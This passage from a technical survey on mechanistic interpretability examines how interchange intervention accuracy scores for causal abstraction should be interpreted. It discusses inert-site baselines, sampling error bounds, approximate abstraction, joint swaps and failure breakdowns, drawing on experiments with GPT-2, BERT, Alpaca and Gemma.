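The first subspace scores higher than the second on average, but lower on pairs where both the position and the labels differ. A benchmark made up only of such pairs would reverse their ranking, although the gap on these pairs is only two out of 37.

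Researchers also choose whether to keep inputs that the network gets wrong. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) generally drop these inputs from *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in language models, because they want to study why models succeed. The resulting score supports a claim only about inputs the network answers correctly.

The filter can change which alignment looks better. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* compares two subspaces on school science questions, one trained on the model's own probabilities and one trained on the correct answers. On the benchmark's filtered pairs, the subspace trained on correct answers scores higher, 71.5% to 70.0%. A second test uses 589 unfiltered pairs and checks whether the intervention makes the model's answer on the base match its answer on the source. On this test, the subspace trained on the model's probabilities scores higher,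 94.8% to 92.4%. It also scores higher on the 111 pairs whose source the model had answered wrongly, 85.9% to 72.1%. The filter removes the inputs on which the subspaces differ most, though the two tests also differ in what counts as a success.

### What a site with no effect scores

Suppose the algorithm is y = v₁ AND v₂, all four inputs are equally common, and we draw the base and the source independently. Swapping v₁ changes the algorithm's output only if the base has v₂ = 1 and the source's v₁ differs from the base's. Each condition has probability one half, so the output should change in a quarter of the pairs.

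Now suppose we align v₁ with a part of the network whose replacement never changes the output. If the network answers every base correctly, it matches the algorithm in the remaining three quarters of the pairs. This site has nothing to do with v₁, and its IIA is 75%. In general, the inert-site score is the probability that the network's ordinary answer on the base equals the answer the algorithm predicts after the swap:

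$$
\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{inert}}=\Pr\big[\,\mathcal{N}(b)=\mathcal{H}_{b\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]
$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(b)$ is the network's output on the base without a swap, and $\mathcal{H}_{b\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on the base after a swap from source $s$. If the network and the algorithm give the same output on every base without a swap, the score equals 1 − c, where c is the share of pairs for which the swap changes the algorithm's output.

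The hand-built conjunction network described earlier scored 81.25%, or 26 of 32 swaps. Two inert sites would have scored 75%, or 24 of 32. But in the digit-adding task, swapping S₁ leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged only if two independent sums of two digits are equal, which happens in 6.7% of pairs. So a score of 75% would be strong evidence in the adding task but no evidence in the AND task.

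We can correct for this difference by rescaling the score:

$$
\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{rescaled}}=\frac{\mathrm{IIA}-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{inert}}}{1-\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{inert}}}
$$

An inert site now scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The conjunction network falls from 81.25% to 25%. To see where the 25% comes from, let a be the success rate on pairs where the algorithm predicts a change, and u the success rate on the other pairs. For a network that is right on every base, the rescaled score works out as

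$$
\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{rescaled}}=a-\frac{1-c}{c}\,(1-u).
$$

The rescaled score is the share of predicted changes that occur, minus a penalty for changes that should not have occurred. The conjunction network makes 4 of the 8 predicted changes and wrongly changes its answer in 2 of the other 24 swaps, which gives 50% − 3 × 8.3% = 25%. The score is negative if the swaps cause more wrong changes than predicted ones.

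The inert-site score also depends on whether we swap variables one at a time or together. If we replace both v₁ and v₂, each from its own randomly drawn source, an inert site scores 62.5% instead of 75%. The conjunction network happens to score 81.25% on these double swaps too, but its rescaled score is now 50%. If we took both variables from the same source, we would learn much less. Any network that answers correctly and keeps all its information about the input in the two sites would then give the source's answer, whichever site carried which variable.

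Real tests can have very high inert-site scores. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports IIA for GPT-2 small on the name-completion task from the discussion of backup heads. The right answer in that task is the name that appears only once. The algorithm has one variable for the repeated name's position and another for its identity.

| Intervention | IIA, position of the name | Rescaled | IIA, identity of the name |
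|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 0% | 100.0% |
| Random subspace | 40.5% | 11% | 99.4% |
| Whole activation | 77.2% | 66% | 95.7% |
| DAS | 79.0% | 69% | 98.8% |
| The paper's own method | 80.1% | 70% | 99.7% |

Under this algorithm, swapping the identity of the repeated name never changes which name the model should output. Leaving the model unchanged therefore gets a perfect score, every real intervention scores slightly worse, and the rescaled score is undefined. The benchmark the task comes from avoids this problem by measuring how far the model's preference between the two names is from the predicted value.

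Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) calibrated their scores similarly in *Interpretability at Scale*. They tested four algorithms that Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, might use to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. When they replaced the learned alignment with a random one, IIA was about 50% for the two algorithms that compare the price with the bounds directly, and about 60% for the two that use the midpoint or treat the bounds as a single variable. They attribute the difference to how often a swap should change the answer.

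The best learned alignments scored 90% and 86% for the first two algorithms, and 70% and 72% for the others. If we treat the random alignments as inert, the rescaled scores are 80% and 72% for the first two and 25% and 30% for the others, which separates the two groups much more clearly. Wu and colleagues rescaled only the colours of their heat maps, with a baseline at the bottom of the scale and Alpaca's 85% accuracy on the task at the top.

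They also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca gets wrong, and the best IIA was 71%. They point out that this is far above the accuracy on those inputs, which is zero by construction, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism but narrowly misses the right answer. However, zero is too low a baseline. Intervening on an inert site leaves Alpaca's wrong answer unchanged, and on a yes-or-no task that answer matches the algorithm's whenever the algorithm predicts that the intervention will change the output. If that happens in about half of the pairs, an inert site also scores about 50% on these inputs. The pattern of scores across layers and positions supports their suggestion better, because it had a correlation of 0.84 with the pattern on ordinary inputs.

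### Testing only the pairs where the answer should change

Another solution is to keep only the pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses such pairs, so a successful swap changes the output, for example from "dog" to "cat". In the AND task, an inert site would then score 0% instead of 75%.

But this restriction leaves part of the hypothesis untested, because the algorithm also predicts when the answer should stay the same. With only two possible answers, a site whose replacement always flipped the answer would score 100%. A swap that damaged the network so badly that it always output False would score 50% in the AND task, since half of the predicted changes are from True to False. Such accidental matches are less likely when there are many possible answers.

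Huang and colleagues test separately whether an intervention changes the answers it should change and preserves the ones it should not. To test whether a subspace carries a city's continent, they copy its value from a prompt about Tokyo into "Paris is in the continent of", where the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They also copy it into "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The final score is the average of the two success rates, weighted equally.

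An inert site fails the first test and passes the second, so it scores 50%. Copying the entire representation of the city does the reverse and also scores about 50%. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes this task, found that copying whole activations scored around or below 50% at every layer of Gemma 2 2B when the target was the country. It reports results separately for sources that ask about an attribute and for sources from Wikipedia. A site that carries nothing can have the same average as one that carries everything, so researchers should report both success rates.

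A useless site can also score above 50%. In the version of the task in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, random subspaces of Gemma 2 2B score 62% for continent, 51% for country and 55% for language at their best layers. This is probably because two cities often share a continent or a language, in which case the expected answer stays the same even when the prompt asks about the swapped attribute.

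### The 2021 study of natural language inference

Geiger and colleagues faced the same problem in 2021, when they applied interchange interventions to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their sentences came from templates with quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, the premise "every baker eats no bread" contradicts the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread". The proposed algorithm works out how each phrase in the premise relates to the matching phrase in the hypothesis, then combines these relations into an answer.

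They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, until it reached 88.5% on a difficult test set. They asked whether it computes each of 13 intermediate relations, and considered dozens of possible locations for each. For every location they used 1,000 examples that BERT labelled correctly, which form a million ordered pairs.

They called a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the algorithm's output, and their heat maps of success rates cover only those pairs. Their main measure was the size of the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gives the predicted answer. The set had to contain at least one impactful pair, so an inert site, which fails every impactful pair, cannot produce a qualifying set. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses the same two-way requirement for what it calls interchange-consistent pairs.

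The best result was a set of 383 examples out of 1,000, from one location in BERT's fourth layer, for the relation between the object noun phrases without their quantifiers (such as "bread" in "no bread"). For the other 12 relations, the largest sets had between 55 and 214 examples. An LSTM, an older type of network, had 46% accuracy on the test set, and none of its sets had more than 25 examples.

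Requiring one impactful pair excludes inert sites, but it is a weak requirement. A set of 383 examples contains more than 146,000 ordered pairs of different examples, and it would qualify even if the algorithm predicted a change in only one of those pairs. Geiger and colleagues also tried 22 similar algorithms whose variable depends on slightly different words. These produced smaller sets, of 88 to 372 examples, so the largest was only 11 examples smaller than the set of 383. Whether a gap of that size would persist in a new sample depends on sampling error.

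### Sampling error

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats scores like IIA as estimates of a population average. Before the test, the researcher declares a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions. For interchange interventions, $\Pi$ covers both the choice of source and the choice of variables to swap. The quantity to estimate, θ, is then the expectation that defines IIA, with its single distribution split into these two. With n independent tests, a result known as Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the observed average $\hat\theta_n$ satisfies

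$$
|\hat\theta_n-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}
$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An interval of ±2 percentage points then requires about 4,600 tests, and ±1 point requires four times as many.

Published tests are often much smaller. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages across 400 pairs, so the inequality gives ±6.8 points. Its error bars show one standard error, at most 2.5 points here, and bars of that width cover the true value only about two thirds of the time. The multiple-choice test in the first table has 122 pairs, so the inequality gives ±12.3 points.

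Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious interval because it holds whatever the true score is. Asiaee notes that exact binomial intervals are also suitable for IIA, and these are narrower when the score is close to 0 or 100%. For 110 successes in 122 independent tests, the binomial interval runs from roughly 83% to 95%. That is still far wider than the 1.5-point gap between the first subspace and DAS. The small error margins that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports for those scores measure variation between training runs, with the same pairs each time.

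To compare two explanations, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same swaps and estimating the average difference, which usually varies less than either score does.

The guarantee applies when the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance and checks the result once. If the researcher instead checks after every 100 tests and stops as soon as the interval lies above 90%, each check gives a lucky streak another chance to produce a wrong conclusion, so the overall chance of error exceeds 5%. Asiaee corrects for this by dividing the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points. A check after n tests gets δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these amounts add up to δ. This makes the interval wider. After 5,000 tests it is ±4.6 points, compared with ±1.9 for a single check.

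Asiaee also uses a narrower interval based on betting. For each possible value of the true score, we imagine a gambler who bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the gambler is unlikely ever to multiply the starting money by 1/δ, so the interval excludes any value against which the gambler does. It excludes wrong values quickly when the results vary little.

Searching many locations and reporting the best one inflates the score in a similar way. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of locations. With 100 locations, estimating each score to within ±2 points requires about 10,400 tests per location instead of 4,600.

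Researchers may also want to concentrate on swaps that are likely to fail. The plain average would then no longer estimate IIA on the declared distribution, but reweighting can correct it. Suppose that 10% of the swaps in the declared distribution are difficult and fail 80% of the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time. The true IIA is 87.5%. If half of our tests come from the difficult swaps, the expected score is 57.5%. If we then count each failure on a difficult swap as 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of a failure and each failure on an easy swap as 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 failures, the expected score returns to 87.5%.

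In Asiaee's version, the sampler mixes in a fixed share of ordinary draws so that no single result gets an enormous weight. The method keeps the estimate correct but did not save any tests in a comparison over five runs. To show that a score was below 70%, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests, and a sampler that learned from past failures needed 118. To show that another score was at least 90%, ordinary sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests, and the learning sampler needed 3,800.

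### How the verdict depends on the swaps

Asiaee applied these methods to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with more than 98% accuracy. The high-level models are reduced versions of this network that keep only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test takes two images and swaps each retained unit independently with probability p. The table shows three ways of reducing the layer to 256 units.

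| How the units were reduced | IIA at p = 0.1 | IIA at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keep units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

With p = 0.1, a swap replaces about 26 of the 256 units, and all three reduced networks demonstrably reach 90%. The best of them needed 64 tests with the betting interval and 1,141 with Hoeffding's inequality. With p = 0.5, a swap replaces about half of the units, and none of the 12 reduced networks in the main comparison reaches 90%. The networks and images are the same in both columns, so the claim "this reduced network is 99% faithful" is incomplete without the value of p.

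The high score at p = 0.1 may have partly the same explanation as the 75% in the AND task. When a swap replaces few units, both networks may keep outputting the base image's digit. An inert-site score for each value of p would show how much of the 99% comes from such cases.

The choice of agreement measure also matters more when the swaps are drastic. In a separate comparison at p = 0.5, counting matching answers gave a score of 67.4%, while a measure based on the full output probabilities gave 57.8%, and the intervals did not overlap. The intervals did overlap when p was 0.2 or below.

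Asiaee tested groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The tests measured recovery rather than IIA. Recovery is the share of the model's lost preference for the right name that returns when the experimenter restores the heads' original states. The estimates ranged from 95.9% to 97.2% for groups of 3 to 13 heads. After 2,000 tests, the Hoeffding intervals were ±7 points and the betting intervals were about ±0.5 points. With the betting method, it took 102 tests to show that the 13 heads recover at least 90%, and 110 to show the same for three heads. So even a statistically secure high recovery score does little to establish that the larger group is the right one.

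Asiaee says that a narrow interval does not show that the metric captures the mechanism of interest. The interval also describes only an average over the declared distribution, so it does not apply to inputs outside that distribution or bound the error on the worst swap, which may fail every time.

### Pairs that share inputs

All these intervals assume independent tests, but researchers often build many pairs from the same few inputs. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports an experiment on models that process images and text in which none of the 384 results shows the predicted answer. The results come from 16 pairs of inputs, each tested at 8 places in the network and 3 positions, and the paper warns that they are not 384 independent problems. If those 16 pairs are unusual, testing them at more places and positions doesn't correct for it.

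The same applies when we pair every input with every other. With 100 inputs, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. If the network processes one input unusually, all 198 pairs containing it may fail together, and another sample of 100 inputs might include no such input or several.

For a sample like the one in the 2021 study, a million independent pairs would give an interval of ±0.14 points. But 1,000 inputs provide only 500 pairs with no input in common, and Hoeffding's inequality gives ±6.1 points for 500 independent pairs. Averaging over all pairs of different inputs is at least as accurate, but the inequality still guarantees only ±6.1 points. When inputs come from templates and are easy to produce, researchers can avoid the problem by drawing two new inputs for every pair.

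## What approximate abstraction guarantees

Testing every possible pair of base and source inputs would give us the exact IIA, but IIA is an average. An exact match between two causal models rules out every failure of certain kinds, but with an IIA of 95%, some sources could still fail on every base. Even at 100%, there could be failures that don't show in the output.

### Exact abstraction

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates abstraction with 99 people voting on a proposition. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, two for the advertisements the campaign can run, and one for the total. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33, keeps only the number of yes votes in each group, and replaces the total with which side won.

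Suppose we force the votes of the first group so that exactly 20 of its members vote yes. We can run the low-level model with these votes, then count each group's votes and see who won. Or we can translate the intervention first, by setting the group's count to 20, and run the high-level model. Exact abstraction requires that both routes end in the same high-level state, for every matched intervention and in every context:

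$$
\tau(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}}(b))=\mathcal{H}_{\omega(\mathbf{i})}(b)
$$

As in the definition of IIA, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The context b is whatever is set outside the models, which for a network is the base input.

The equation compares complete high-level states, so both the group counts and the winner have to match. It covers only interventions that have a high-level counterpart. Forcing a single voter's vote has no counterpart, because the group's count would still depend on the other 32 people. Exact abstraction therefore does not constrain the result of that intervention, or of interventions on parts of the network that the alignment leaves out.

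### The largest error

Few scientific models meet this standard. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, discuss a high-level model of El Niño that condenses detailed maps of wind and sea temperature into two variables and predicts the outcome only roughly. They measure such a model by its largest error:

$$
d(\mathcal{L},\mathcal{H})=\max_{\mathbf{i},\,b}\; d_{\mathcal{H}}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_{\mathbf{i}}(b)),\,\mathcal{H}_{\omega(\mathbf{i})}(b)\big)
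$$

Here $d_{\mathcal{H}}$ is a distance between two high-level states. (The full definition also uses the most favourable translation between the two models' contexts, but there is no translation to choose when the network and the algorithm take the same inputs.) If the largest error is at most α, no matched intervention in any context can produce an error above α. Beckers and colleagues prove that α = 0 is equivalent to exact abstraction. They let the researcher choose the distance, which may give zero weight to variables that don't matter for the researcher's purpose.

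A maximum can be too strict, since a single bizarre intervention determines it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F. In principle, someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a useful theory of room temperature need not cover that case. They therefore offer several probabilistic versions:

- Average the error over contexts, then take the worst intervention.
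- Calculate the probability that the error reaches some size β, then take the worst intervention. If errors are simply right or wrong, this is the same as the average.
- Average over contexts and also over the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, weighted by how likely each is. Then take the worst high-level intervention.

All of these still take a maximum over interventions of some kind, whereas IIA does not. To see the difference, take a network that adds three digits correctly on all 1,000 inputs. Location L₁ carries the sum of the first two digits, S₁, but the state it takes on the input (0, 9, 4) is slightly unusual. When we copy that state into a base whose third digit is 5 or more, the network gives a wrong answer. All other swaps succeed. If we count only whether the output is right, the same defect gives four different error rates:

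| What we average over | What we take the worst of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All pairs of base and source | 100% |
| Bases | Sources | 50% |
| Bases, and sources with the same S₁ | Values of S₁ | 0.5% |
| Bases and all sources | Nothing | 0.05% |

The last row corresponds to an IIA of 99.95%. The third row is ten times higher because only 100 of the 1,000 sources have S₁ = 9, and the unusual one is among them.

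### From the maximum to the mean

Geiger and colleagues define approximate abstraction broadly enough to cover all of these choices. The researcher picks a measure of the similarity between two high-level states, a probability distribution over the matched interventions, and a statistic that reduces the similarities to one number. IIA is the special case where the similarity is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not, and the statistic is the expected value.

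In one example, Geiger and colleagues compare a model that adds any two whole numbers with a model that adds only multiples of ten. If we translate between the models by rounding every number down to a multiple of ten, they disagree by 10 whenever the last digits of the two numbers add up to 10 or more. Geiger and colleagues calculate a mean error of 4.5, because this happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The largest error is 10, and the exact-match score would be 55%.

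An average accuracy of 100% guarantees as much as a maximum error of zero, provided that every swap has some chance of being drawn, because a single failure would pull the average below 100%. When some swaps fail, a maximum error based on right and wrong answers is the same whether one swap in a million fails or all of them do. The mean distinguishes these cases, which is a good reason to report it, but a mean below 100% doesn't limit how bad any particular failure can be.

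Suppose that in another adding network, L₁ cannot hold a number above 17. Every swap from a source that starts with two nines then gives an answer that is too small by 1. Ten of the 1,000 sources start with two nines, so the IIA for S₁ is 99%. The network with one unusual state has a higher IIA, but its wrong answers could be off by as much as 18, so the network with the lower IIA is better for anyone who needs the answer to be roughly right.

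The distribution also matters more for a mean. Beckers and Halpern criticize an earlier definition of abstraction that compares probability distributions over outcomes, because a well-chosen distribution can hide significant differences between two models. IIA avoids part of this problem because it compares the models on each swap, so opposite errors don't cancel out. But failures will still barely lower IIA if the distribution rarely draws the pairs that produce them.

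### From all variables to the output

Checking only the output can miss a difference in how the algorithm and the network set their variables, even when the score is perfect. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores whether a subject is singular or plural in a variable A. It uses A to choose the verb, and also copies A into a variable B to use for a pronoun later in the text. The network has a site for each variable, but it fills both directly from the subject instead of copying one from the other.

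Swapping A's state between a singular and a plural subject changes the verb, and swapping B's state does not. Both results match the algorithm's predictions, so the IIA for the verb is 100% for both variables. But in the algorithm, swapping A also changes B, and in the network it does not. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, B has the wrong value after half of the swaps of A. Anyone who edited A to change both the verb and the pronoun would get a sentence in which the two don't match.

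Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that even perfect IIA does not guarantee causal abstraction, because intermediate variables may be inconsistent. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing the state at B's site after each swap, or by testing a later output that depends on that state.

### What a score of 95% bounds

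If the IIA is exactly 95% on the declared distribution, the failing pairs have a total weight of 5%. This limits how often any large group of pairs can fail, because a group that makes up a share w of the distribution has a failure rate of at most 0.05/w.

| Group of pairs | Share of all pairs | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bases from one of two equally common templates | 50% | 10% |
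| Swaps of v₁ in the AND task that should change the output | 25% | 20% |
| Bases from one of ten equally common templates | 10% | 50% |
| Sources in the adding task with S₁ = 4 | 5% | 100% |

The same reasoning applies to individual sources. Let f(s) be the share of bases on which source s fails. The average of f over sources is 5%. Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative, then gives

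$$
\Pr\big[f(s)\ge t\big]\le\frac{0.05}{t}.
$$

With t = 20%, at most 25% of sources fail on 20% or more of the bases. If there were more such sources, they alone would contribute more than 25% × 20% = 5% to the failure rate. This percentage weights sources by the sampling distribution, so a source that we draw twice as often counts twice as much. By the same argument, at most 25% of bases fail with 20% or more of the sources.

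With t = 100%, the bound allows 5% of sources to fail on every base. In the adding task, these could be all 50 sources whose first two digits sum to 4. The general claim that L₁ carries the sum would then be false for one of the sum's 19 values. Alternatively, every source could fail on 5% of the bases, with no value worse than another. The score is 95% in both cases, so we need a breakdown of the failures to distinguish them.

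For the same reason, the score doesn't guarantee anything about a particular input. If we draw a new source from the same distribution, there is at most a 25% chance that it fails on 20% or more of the bases. But a particular source, such as (0, 4, 7), may always fail.

Averaging over variables can also hide low accuracy on one of them. If the average over two equally weighted variables is 95%, one may score only 90%. With 20 equally weighted variables, one may fail on every swap.

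A change of distribution can weaken the guarantee by an amount we can calculate. If no pair becomes more than three times as common, the failure rate is at most 15%. If some pairs become 20 times as common, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A limit on the largest error, by contrast, holds under every distribution over the same swaps.

### Perfect single swaps, imperfect joint swaps

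Even a network that scores 100% on the output when we swap each variable separately can fail when we swap two variables at once.

A network with two true-or-false inputs could store them at two sites, h₁ and h₂, and keep copies, r₁ and r₂, in places that the alignment ignores. It outputs r₁ AND r₂ if both sites disagree with their copies, and h₁ AND h₂ otherwise. On an ordinary run, the sites agree with their copies, so the network is right on every input.

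The proposed algorithm is v₁ AND v₂, with v₁ aligned to h₁ and v₂ to h₂. If we swap one site, at most one site differs from its copy, and the network outputs h₁ AND h₂ as predicted. Every single-site swap succeeds, so the IIA is 100%.

Now we replace both sites in the same run. If all inputs are equally common, both new values differ from the base's values a quarter of the time. The network then falls back on its copies:

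| Base values (also the copies) | Values swapped in | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Two of these four combinations fail, and all 16 combinations are equally likely, so the joint score is 14 out of 16, or 87.5%. The shortfall looks mild partly because AND gives the same answer for most inputs. An inert site scores 62.5% on joint swaps, so the rescaled score is 67%. If the two variables were digits and the output was the two-digit number they form, the same trick would still score 100% on single swaps but 19% on joint swaps, because both digits differ from the base's 81% of the time.

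The copies serve as a fallback, like the backup heads in GPT-2. Testing one variable at a time cannot reveal this fallback, however many pairs the test includes. Beckers and colleagues insist on intervening on several variables at once because variables sometimes act together, and then only a joint intervention can distinguish two models.

Researchers must also decide how to weight joint swaps against single ones. Méloux and colleagues first draw the number of variables to change, with every number equally likely, and then draw the variables. With two variables, half of the tests are single swaps and half are joint. The network above would score 93.75% on this mixture, so it is better to report the two scores separately.

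### States that no input produces

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines interchange abstraction as agreement under all swaps, including joint swaps with a separate source for each group of variables. It shows that interchange abstraction is the same as constructive abstraction restricted to internal states that inputs produce. The fallback network fails this condition, although it passes every swap made one at a time.

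| Condition | Internal states covered | Joint swaps | What must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive abstraction | All states the alignment can translate | Yes | All high-level variables |
| Interchange abstraction | States that some input produces | Yes | All high-level variables |
| 100% IIA with joint swaps | States that some input produces | Yes | Output |
| 100% IIA with single swaps | States that some input produces | No | Output |

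Each condition implies the ones below it. The gap between the first two depends on how the researcher builds the alignment. Geiger and colleagues allow an alignment to leave some states without a translation. If the researcher derives the alignment from runs on actual inputs, states that no input produces have no translation, and constructive abstraction ignores them too.

In an example from Méloux and colleagues, a system has an intermediate variable M that can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but its inputs only produce 0 or 2. The system's output depends on whether M exceeds 1.5. One high-level model tests whether M is at least 2, and another tests whether M is at least 1. They disagree only when M is 1, so interchange interventions, which copy states from ordinary runs, cannot show which model is right.

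The difference doesn't affect a general claim about how the system processes its own inputs, but it matters if someone intends to set M by hand. For example, a researcher who steers a language model by adding a vector to its activations may create states that no input produces, and a perfect interchange score guarantees nothing about those states.

### Tests on systems with known answers

Méloux and colleagues also tested such measures in practice. They simulated ten systems whose correct high-level explanation is known, including a gas, a logic circuit, a gene network and a 6502 computer chip. They then deliberately broke each explanation and compared more than thirty metrics on the valid and broken versions. Each metric gave an error scaled from 0 to 1, with a target of at most 0.10 for a valid explanation and at least 0.15 for a broken one. Only causal metrics reliably separated the two.

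They propose a metric called the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). IIA copies a state from another run, whereas CAE sets the low-level system to a state that represents a chosen value of a high-level variable. CAE also adds random noise to parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant, and counts any effect of that noise as an error.

Six more experiments use tiny models with one subtle flaw each. For every metric, Méloux and colleagues tested for a statistically significant difference between 100 runs on the valid version and 100 runs on the flawed one.

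| Flaw in the explanation | IIA | CAE without noise | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ignores a resource that affects the outcome | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 2. Ignores a dormant backup path | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| 3. Gives the wrong value for an intermediate variable | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| 4. Treats a variable with no effect as a cause | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| 5. Is wrong about a state that no input produces | Detected | Detected | Detected |
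| 6. Treats a real cause as having no effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

As defined here, IIA should detect flaws 4 and 6, whereas in the benchmark it caught flaws 4 and 5. Both counts are two out of six. For flaw 6, the system computes m = 2x + 1 and then y = 1.5m + 0.5, while the explanation says that y = 3x + 2 regardless of m. If the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 2, swapping m changes the system's output from 5 to 8, but the explanation predicts that it will stay at 5. An ordinary interchange test would detect this mismatch. Flaw 5 is the example with M from above, which copying states from ordinary runs should miss. The benchmark's results on flaws 5 and 6 therefore probably reflect how it implements IIA.

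Flaw 3 is a flaw only if the explanation's m is meant to equal the system's m. The system computes m = 2x and outputs m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and outputs ⅔m + 3. With x = 3, m is 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, and both output 9. Their outputs still agree after any swap of m. CAE detects the flaw because it sets m to the same number in both models: with m = 6, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. If the alignment instead maps the system's 6 to the explanation's 9, the outputs match. So IIA can support the claim that a site distinguishes the values of a variable and that later steps use them correctly, but it cannot determine which numbers the site represents.

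Flaws 1 and 2 are in parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. In the backup experiment, the output is m OR (a XOR b), where a and b are variables treated as irrelevant in the explanation. The extra path, a XOR b, affects the output only if something changes a and b independently, which does not happen on ordinary runs. Exact abstraction permits such a path, so missing it does not mean that IIA fails at its own task. The noise test checks a separate claim, that the ignored parts are inert.

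That test is harder to apply to a trained network. Many of the components an alignment leaves out carry the aligned state to the output, so adding noise to them would make even a correct explanation fail. Méloux and colleagues classify such components as internal and exempt them. A researcher studying a language model would first have to decide which components count as internal.

Their evidence is also limited as a guide to neural networks. Only one of the ten systems is a network, a small transformer compiled from a sorting program. Most of the systems have no ignored parts to test, so support for adding noise comes mainly from the small experiments. And the alignments are fixed in advance, so the results do not cover alignments that a researcher fits to data.

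For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for the causal metrics to separate valid from broken explanations, but this number applies to flaws that show up often. Méloux and colleagues also tested a flaw in the transformer's explanation that appears only when the first item in a list is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a list of ℓ items. They calculate that detecting this flaw with 95% power takes about 2.5ℓ interventions. The number of interventions needed did not depend on the size of the network.

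If a flaw makes a share p of swaps fail, we need roughly 3/p independent swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The adding network with one unusual state fails on 0.05% of pairs, so we would need about 6,000 swaps.

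## What a partial score can mean

Suppose 70% of the swaps for an alignment succeed. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether the algorithm is then a mostly correct description of the network or a completely misleading one. The score alone can't answer this, because very different situations can produce it:

- The network follows the algorithm, but failures are scattered over the pairs without any pattern.
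- The network follows the algorithm on some inputs and does something else on the rest.
- The site carries only part of the variable that the researcher assigned to it.
- Several mechanisms contribute to the answer on the same input, and the algorithm describes only one of them.

Each of these calls for a different correction to the general claim. To tell them apart, we have to look at which pairs fail.

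### A site that carries part of the variable

In a toy task from *Bucketing the Good Apples*, GPT-2 small reads six tokens and outputs the truth value of (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃. Each of the three conditions compares two of the tokens (o₃, for example, is true if the second and fourth tokens are equal) and is true about half the time. After fine-tuning, the model is right on 99.7% of test inputs.

The experimenters deliberately started with a crude hypothesis whose only variable is the final output, o₅. DAS found a site for o₅ with near-perfect IIA at the last token, and another four tokens earlier with an IIA of about 78%.

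Suppose the earlier site really carries only o₃. After a swap, the network combines the source's o₃ with the base's own value of o₁ AND o₂, which we can call o₄. The hypothesis predicts the source's whole output instead. If the three conditions are independent, o₄ is true for a quarter of inputs, and the pairs divide as follows:

| Base's o₄ | Source's o₄ | Share of pairs | Predicted output | Network's output | Success rate |
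|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 56.25% | Source's o₃ | Source's o₃ | 100% |
| True | True | 6.25% | True | True | 100% |
| False | True | 18.75% | True | Source's o₃ | 50% |
| True | False | 18.75% | Source's o₃ | True | 50% |

Swaps always succeed when the two inputs agree on o₄, which happens in 62.5% of pairs, and succeed half the time otherwise. The IIA is therefore 62.5% + 18.75% = 81.25%. (The hand-built conjunction network also scored 81.25%, but for a different reason: each of its hidden units mixed both inputs.)

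The measured 78% is close to this figure, but many other faults would produce similar scores. The breakdown of failures is better evidence. If the site carries o₃, the failures should occur almost entirely in pairs that disagree on o₄. If the failures are scattered, they should be equally common in all four rows.

We could correct the claim by restricting it to inputs where o₄ is false, because the output then equals o₃, which the site carries. Or we could keep all the inputs and change the label from o₅ to o₃. The second claim is much stronger, and a direct search supports it, having found o₃ at the same position and layer.

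### The interchangeability graph

The breakdown above requires knowing that o₄ matters. *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a way to find such a distinction without knowing it in advance. The experimenters run every swap among a sample of inputs that the model answers correctly, and draw a graph with one node for each input. An edge joins two inputs if the swaps in both directions give the predicted output for every variable of the algorithm. An interchange-consistent set is a clique in this graph, meaning a group of inputs in which every pair has an edge.

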